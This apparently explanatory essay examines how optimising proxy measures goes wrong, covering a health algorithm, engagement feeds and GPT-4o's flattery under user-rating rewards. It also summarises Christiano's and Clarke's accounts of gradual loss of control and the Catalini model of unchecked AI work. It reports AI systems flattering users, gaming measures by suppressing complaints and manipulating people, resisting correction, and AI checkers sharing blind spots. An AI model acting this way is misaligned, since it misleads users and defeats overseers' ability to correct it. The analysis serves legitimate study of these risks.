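| Engagement-ranked feeds | Predicted reactions | Missing attribute | Experiments with stated preferences |
| GPT-4o update | Mixed rewards, including user ratings | Behaviour changed in response to the measure | Withdrawal and new tests |

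The health algorithm used spending as a proxy for need, and that error was present before any optimisation. Patients didn't run up bills to raise their scores, and even a perfect prediction of spending would have been wrong about need. Stopping training early or keeping the model close to an older one would not have fixed this. The trial repair changed only the label, keeping the same kind of data and training process.

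Engagement ranking doesn't measure whether people are glad to have seen a post. Twitter's feed had not minimized this satisfaction, since users wanted its tweets slightly more than the most recent ones overall. For much of the feed, people react to the same posts they want to see, and the conflict between the two was visible mainly in politics. Adding a measure of stated preference to the ranking is therefore likely to help most with political posts, although it could narrow the range of views people see.

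Thumbs-up ratings became a less reliable measure of GPT-4o's quality because the model changed. A thumbs-up may have been decent evidence of quality for earlier versions' answers. Training then made agreeable answers more common, and a thumbs-up is most misleading for those. Developers who face this problem need a check that isn't part of the reward, and they have to repeat it as the model changes. Feeds could develop the same problem more slowly if people learn to write whatever the algorithm promotes.

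### Why some errors take years to find

Deployment exposes a system to many more people and situations than a test can include. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one such case, while 500 million conversations would include about 50,000. Rudner and Toner write that the most worrying mistakes are often slow and subtle, and appear only over a long time or at a large scale.

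The flattery in GPT-4o wasn't rare. OpenAI's tests missed it because they measured other things, but it became obvious within days because users could see the model lavishly praising poor ideas.

A patient whom the care-management algorithm passed over had no such evidence. She probably didn't know she had a score, and she couldn't compare it with the scores of healthier people. Her doctor would also have struggled to detect the problem. Suppose the number of chronic conditions varies among patients with a standard deviation of three. A researcher would then need about 140 patients from each group with similar scores to have an 80% chance of detecting the average difference of one condition. Few doctors see that many. The company had enough patients, but the industry judged these tools by predicted cost, and the algorithm looked fair by that measure.

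Obermeyer and colleagues could find the error because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, its objective and separate records of patients' health. Outside researchers seldom get all of these, because companies keep widely used algorithms secret.

Some systems also prevent their users from collecting evidence of mistakes. An employer that rejects an applicant because of a low score never finds out how well she would have done the job. Its performance records will contain only people the software favoured, and if most of them do well, the software will appear to work. To discover the software's mistakes, the employer would have to hire some applicants with low scores, or at least have people assess them without seeing the score.

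Feeds are harder still, because there may be no unaffected group to compare with. People who use a chronological feed still read posts by writers who have learned what the algorithm promotes, and they may follow accounts it once recommended.

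## What follows when only measurable work is automated

If machines took over only the work that people can measure, a police force or a company would have very capable help in raising its figures, but much less help in deciding whether those were the right figures to raise. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that a whole society could gradually lose control of its direction this way, even without a dramatic failure.

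### Christiano's argument

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search for a message that will persuade him. Both methods need only a quick measure of success. Neither works for helping Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because that requires understanding the question. Machine learning makes it possible to try far more strategies, so it widens the existing gap in how well people can pursue easily measured goals and other goals.

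Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and institutions that use machine learning to pursue those goals gain an advantage over those that don't. In one of Christiano's examples, law enforcement tries to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. At first, these figures may improve because there is less crime. Eventually the system improves them by hiding police failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens.

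For a while, people notice such problems, improve the measures and ban the worst tricks. The argument depends most on the claim that, as the systems grow more complex, people can no longer work out the repairs by reasoning and use trial and error for those too, which requires another measure. For example, an oversight board might train a system to detect suppressed complaints and judge it by how much the public trusts the board. The repair then has the same weakness as what it was meant to fix. In the end, a serious reform would lower the scores that millions of systems are working to raise, so those systems would in effect act against it.

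There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a time, and a country that holds back falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this outcome "going out with a whimper" and separately discusses the danger of AI systems that seek influence for themselves. The post describes what failure would look like but doesn't predict it. In the comments, Christiano wrote that in the median outcome, people make AI systems follow human intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe.

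Some steps of the argument have better support than others. Exact scores do help machines improve, although AI has since become much better at unscored work too. Feeds ranked by engagement show that institutions will use a convenient measure to guide their decisions. The claim that repairs must eventually fail has no comparable evidence.

### Whether repairs keep up

People have often tried a new method on everything and then dropped the uses that didn't work. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later used it to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he took vinegar off the list, the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he stopped using the algorithm to plan his diet.

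Dantzig could spot the plan's absurd mistakes before he ate anything, but a measure that people act on every day can mislead them for longer. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gives the example of CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, which also affects officers' pay and promotion. It made cities safer at first, but officers also learned to under-report crime. In one year, according to a podcast that Clarke cites, New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers put the true fall at about 40%. If the police had originally recorded every crime, these rough figures would mean that two-thirds of the remaining crimes were missing from the data. People did eventually discover the under-reporting.

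One commenter on Christiano's post argues that people would catch AI systems gaming their measures, because a system that learns by trial and error has to try its tricks on people. If its goal is to reduce crime figures, it might lengthen the form for reporting a crime, and people would quickly see why reports had fallen. They would have to patch the system many times before it found a trick they couldn't detect, and by then they would know a lot about how such systems fail.

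Repeated patching also selects for tricks that are hard to see. Suppose ten tricks would raise a system's score, nine crude and one subtle. Each year, people have a 90% chance of catching each crude trick but only a 5% chance of catching the subtle one. After two years, each crude trick has a 1% chance of still working, while the subtle one has a 90% chance. Patching has done a lot of good, but whether it has done enough depends on how much harm the subtle trick can do.

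Clarke asks why people wouldn't simply stop using the systems once they saw the trend, and gives five reasons:

- Each organisation gains by using them, even if everyone loses.
- The people who profit lobby against limits.
- The measured results look good, so it is unclear whether anything is wrong.
- Society comes to depend on the systems and loses the skills to replace them.
- The systems themselves may work against correction.

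The first three have already delayed action on climate change. Clarke's example of a people permanently losing influence is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Individual Māori tribes gained by trading land for guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed. But the trade gave the British land, which they used to gain control.

In a comment on Clarke's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that the New Zealand case fits well and thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect people to get stuck. But the British had their own aims, so the case mostly supports a prediction about AI systems that resist correction. Climate change seems a closer comparison for AI systems that don't resist, since governments have acted on it far too slowly but can still act.

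Shah also questioned whether AI would make institutions harder to inspect, because researchers can examine a machine-learning system more closely than a human brain. An institution that replaced its staff one by one might therefore stay about as easy to inspect as it is now. Another commenter replied that it is easier to ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page than to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post. Clarke added that competition might favour designs quite unlike human institutions, and that people would understand those designs less well.

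It is also unclear how bad the outcome would be. Clarke's possibilities range from slow human extinction to a world that falls short of what the future could have offered but is still much better than today's, because people corrected the proxies along the way to capture much of what they value.

### Better measures and better reasoning

AI can also measure things that were once too expensive to measure. In the study of values on X, a language model labelled the values in users' posts far faster than people could have. A city could have AI systems interview thousands of residents about crimes they never reported, then compare the answers with the police figures.

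This would help most if nobody's pay or training depended on the new measure. Police chiefs whose bonuses depended on the interviews would have a reason to influence what residents said. A measure kept for audits is more likely to stay accurate, but organisations are tempted to turn their best measure into a target.

AI may also help people reason about goals. In the comments on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argued that a slow decline would be unstable. If people had AI systems that roughly followed their intentions, they would immediately use them to build better ones and to reverse things like manipulative feeds, and if they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano still thought the most likely failures would come after people had avoided obvious disasters for a while, but he agreed that an AI takeover could follow within about a year.

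Shulman's hopeful case requires people to recognise good advice. People can safely use a reform proposed by a flawed AI system if they can test it, but when nobody can judge the proposal, they are again choosing whatever looks best. In the earlier test of research judgement, the best model barely did better than guessing, so AI couldn't yet supply the missing judgement, at least in that field.

### When unchecked work pays

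Catalini and colleagues use economics to reach a conclusion similar to Christiano's. Their model compares what machines can affordably do with what people can affordably check. It predicts that companies will use unchecked AI work because other people bear much of the loss when it fails.

Suppose a company's AI writes 1,000 inspection reports a year, and 20 of them each contain a serious mistake that eventually costs someone $5,000, for a total loss of $100,000. Checking every report costs $40,000 and catches 90% of the mistakes, which prevents $90,000 of losses. But if the company bears only a tenth of the losses, checking saves it $9,000, so it makes more money by not checking. Checking would be worth the cost to the company only if it bore more than about 44% of the losses.

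Catalini and colleagues call the harmful part of unchecked output a "Trojan Horse" externality, because it looks like useful production until the damage appears. Its size is

$$X_A=(1-\tau)(1-s_v)L_a$$

where $L_a$ is the amount of AI work, $s_v$ the share of it that people can verify, and $\tau$ how closely the AI follows human intentions, from 0 to 1. With 100 units of AI work, 60 of which people can verify, and $\tau$ = 0.9, the harmful output is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4 units. If AI work triples and people can still verify only 60 units, it rises to 0.1 × 0.8 × 300 = 24. At the extreme is what they call a Hollow Economy, in which measured output soars while people get less and less of use from it.

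The incentive to skip checks follows from the assumption that companies bear only part of the loss, which is plausible in many industries. There is also some evidence of similar behaviour among workers. Catalini and colleagues cite the management scholar Ethan Mollick, who describes employees using AI to produce more while hiding it from their managers. Catalini and colleagues' prediction that AI will drift away from human intentions has a weaker basis. They assume that $\tau$ tends to fall whenever the measurability gap is positive, and by more when the gap is larger. In the earlier example, the gap was minus 5 points even though people couldn't afford to check a fifth of all tasks, so the equation gives no drift.

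Buyers can discipline sellers by avoiding products that only look good if they can tell which ones those are. Suppose a checked report is worth $100 to a buyer and an unchecked one $40. A report costs $10 to produce and another $30 to check. If half the sellers check their reports and buyers can't tell which, buyers will pay about $70. Sellers then make $30 on a checked report and $60 on an unchecked one, so they stop checking and the price falls to $40.

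A trusted guarantee reverses this. The seller who checks can now charge $100 and make $60, while the one who doesn't makes $30. Catalini expects companies to compete on such guarantees, and calls the business "liability as a service", according to Murray. Guarantees work well for reports that fail within months, but much less well if the damage appears after fifteen years, when the seller may no longer exist. Market discipline is therefore weakest for long-delayed outcomes, which are also the hardest to codify.

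### The loss of junior work

Checking takes experience, and people gain much of it by doing routine work that machines can now do. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training the missing junior loop. In the simple version of their model, the stock of experience $S$ changes at the rate

$$\dot S=T_m+T_{sim}-dS$$

where $T_m$ is the share of their time that people spend on measurable work, $T_{sim}$ the share they spend on deliberate practice such as simulations, and $d$ the rate at which experience is lost. The stock eventually settles at $(T_m+T_{sim})/d$.

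Suppose people lose a tenth of their experience each year, spend half their time on measurable work and do no simulated practice. Their stock of experience settles at 5. If automation cuts measurable work to a tenth of their time, the stock falls slowly, to 4.6 after one year, 2.5 after ten and eventually 1. In the model, the cost of checking is inversely proportional to experience, so it rises by only 8% in the first year but doubles within ten. Companies could therefore stop training juniors for years before they noticed a shortage of people able to check the work.

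The 80% drop assumes that people learn nothing from checking. If an hour of checking teaches half as much as an hour of doing the work, and people spend all their remaining time checking both before and after automation, the stock falls from 7.5 to 5.5, a drop of 27%. Nobody knows the right figure for how much checking teaches, and it probably varies by profession. A junior who finds out which of the AI's answers were wrong will learn more than one who only approves the answers.

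The best data come from a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, cited by Catalini and colleagues, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaces people's work, while employment was stable or grew where AI mostly assists workers. Murray describes the result as a fall of around 16%, but the figure is relative to a comparison group, so these workers' employment may have fallen by less.

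Evidence about skills is more limited. A 2019 study of robotic surgery, also cited by Catalini and colleagues, found that trainee surgeons had to learn in unofficial ways once robots had reduced their part in operations. But experiments have found that AI assistance helps less-skilled workers most, which could make juniors more worth hiring. There is evidence that some early-career jobs are disappearing, but the later shortage of checkers is still a prediction.

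### AI that checks AI

A company without enough experienced people can have one AI system check another. Suppose the first makes a mistake in 10% of its reports and the second catches 90% of mistakes, whatever their kind. Only 1% of reports would then have an undetected mistake, and a third system that also caught 90%, independently of the second, would cut this to 0.1%. But if half of the mistakes are of a kind that all the systems miss, and each checker catches 90% of the rest, 5.5% of reports would have an undetected mistake after the first check and 5.05% after the second. Adding more checkers of the same kind could never bring the figure below 5%, although they would agree with one another on nearly everything.

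Catalini and colleagues warn that this agreement would create false confidence. In their model, using AI to verify AI multiplies the rate of drift by a penalty for shared errors, which they assume is much larger than one. They support the idea with studies showing that neural networks are overconfident on unfamiliar data and that repeated training on AI-generated data makes models worse. These studies don't measure how often an AI author and an AI checker miss the same mistake.

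Scale AI's rubric experiment provides more direct but mixed evidence. The strong AI judge had the same weaknesses as the weak one but made far fewer mistakes. When the rubric left something out, every judge that used it made the same error.

This suggests the penalty depends on how the checker works. A second copy of the same model with the same instructions and documents adds little. A checker from another developer, with different instructions and a way to run the code or look up the original records, should share fewer of the model's mistakes. A sound proof checker is an extreme case, since its result doesn't depend on whether the argument looks convincing. One large penalty for all AI checking is too pessimistic for tasks with checkers like these, though it may be about right when one model grades another's strategy memo.

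### How fast institutions change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mostly by how quickly people and organisations can change. They reject the view that superintelligence would remove this limit. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues that in safety-critical fields, use lags decades behind invention.

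If they are right, Christiano's period of successful repairs could last a long time. When hospitals adopt a system in different years, those still without it serve as a comparison group, which makes its errors easier to find. Staff also keep their old skills for longer, so a bad system is easier to withdraw. Christiano thought a year or so might separate lost control from an AI takeover, but that would be hard to reconcile with their view, since AI would first have to take over institutions that change slowly.

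But organisations that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to repair the damage. In the junior-work example, experience declines over decades, so a gradual transition doesn't prevent the loss. Clarke similarly argues that people notice harm that arrives quickly but have little time to respond, and that they may ignore harm that arrives slowly, as with climate change.

The pace of automation also varies between industries. Hospitals have good reason to wait for evidence because they face regulators and lawsuits. A social media company could deploy an engagement-ranked feed without proving that it was good for anyone, and some software companies already ship code that nobody has fully audited. Institutions slow automation most where someone is held responsible for mistakes, so the view that change will be slow is least reassuring in industries without that accountability.

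Kapoor and colleagues regard existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Here, resilience would include keeping some people able to work without AI, and keeping records that no AI system is trained to improve.

### What would separate the two accounts

Christiano expects incomes to rise and official statistics to look good for a while even if people are losing control, so his pessimistic account is hard to refute with ordinary evidence. A fair test needs measurements that AI systems aren't optimized to improve.

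| Observation | If people are losing control | If repairs are keeping up |
|---|---|---|
| Target figures compared with independent ones, such as recorded crime and surveys of victims | The gap widens as organisations use more AI | The gap stays small, or closes after repairs |
| Time taken to discover a faulty proxy | Grows | Shrinks |
| Attempts to withdraw a harmful system | Fail, or cause severe disruption | Succeed at a tolerable cost |
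| Mistakes planted in work for AI checkers | Different systems miss the same ones | Different systems miss different ones |
| Mistakes planted in work for newly trained people | They catch fewer than earlier trainees did | They catch at least as many |

METR's comparison of maintainers' judgments with automated tests is an early example of the first test, but its estimates were too uncertain to show whether the gap between the two was widening. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering model is encouraging because the company replaced it within days, but it had an earlier version ready and the fault was easy to see.

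Discovery times can mislead, because a fault that nobody has found has no discovery time. If people found obvious faults faster but missed the subtle ones, the average discovery time would fall even as subtle faults accumulated. Auditors could avoid this by examining a random sample of systems in depth, including ones that seem to work well.

A company can easily test whether two AI checkers share errors by planting mistakes and counting how many both miss. If each checker misses 10% of the planted mistakes, and their misses are independent, both will miss about 1%. If both miss the same 5%, they share a large blind spot, and a company that assumes they are independent will underestimate its undetected errors by a factor of five.

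The test for newly trained people takes longest because the people who will be senior checkers in the late 2030s are only now starting their careers. Employers could get an earlier indication by randomly assigning some trainees to do routine work by hand and others to supervise AI. After two or three years, they could give both groups the same flawed work to check.
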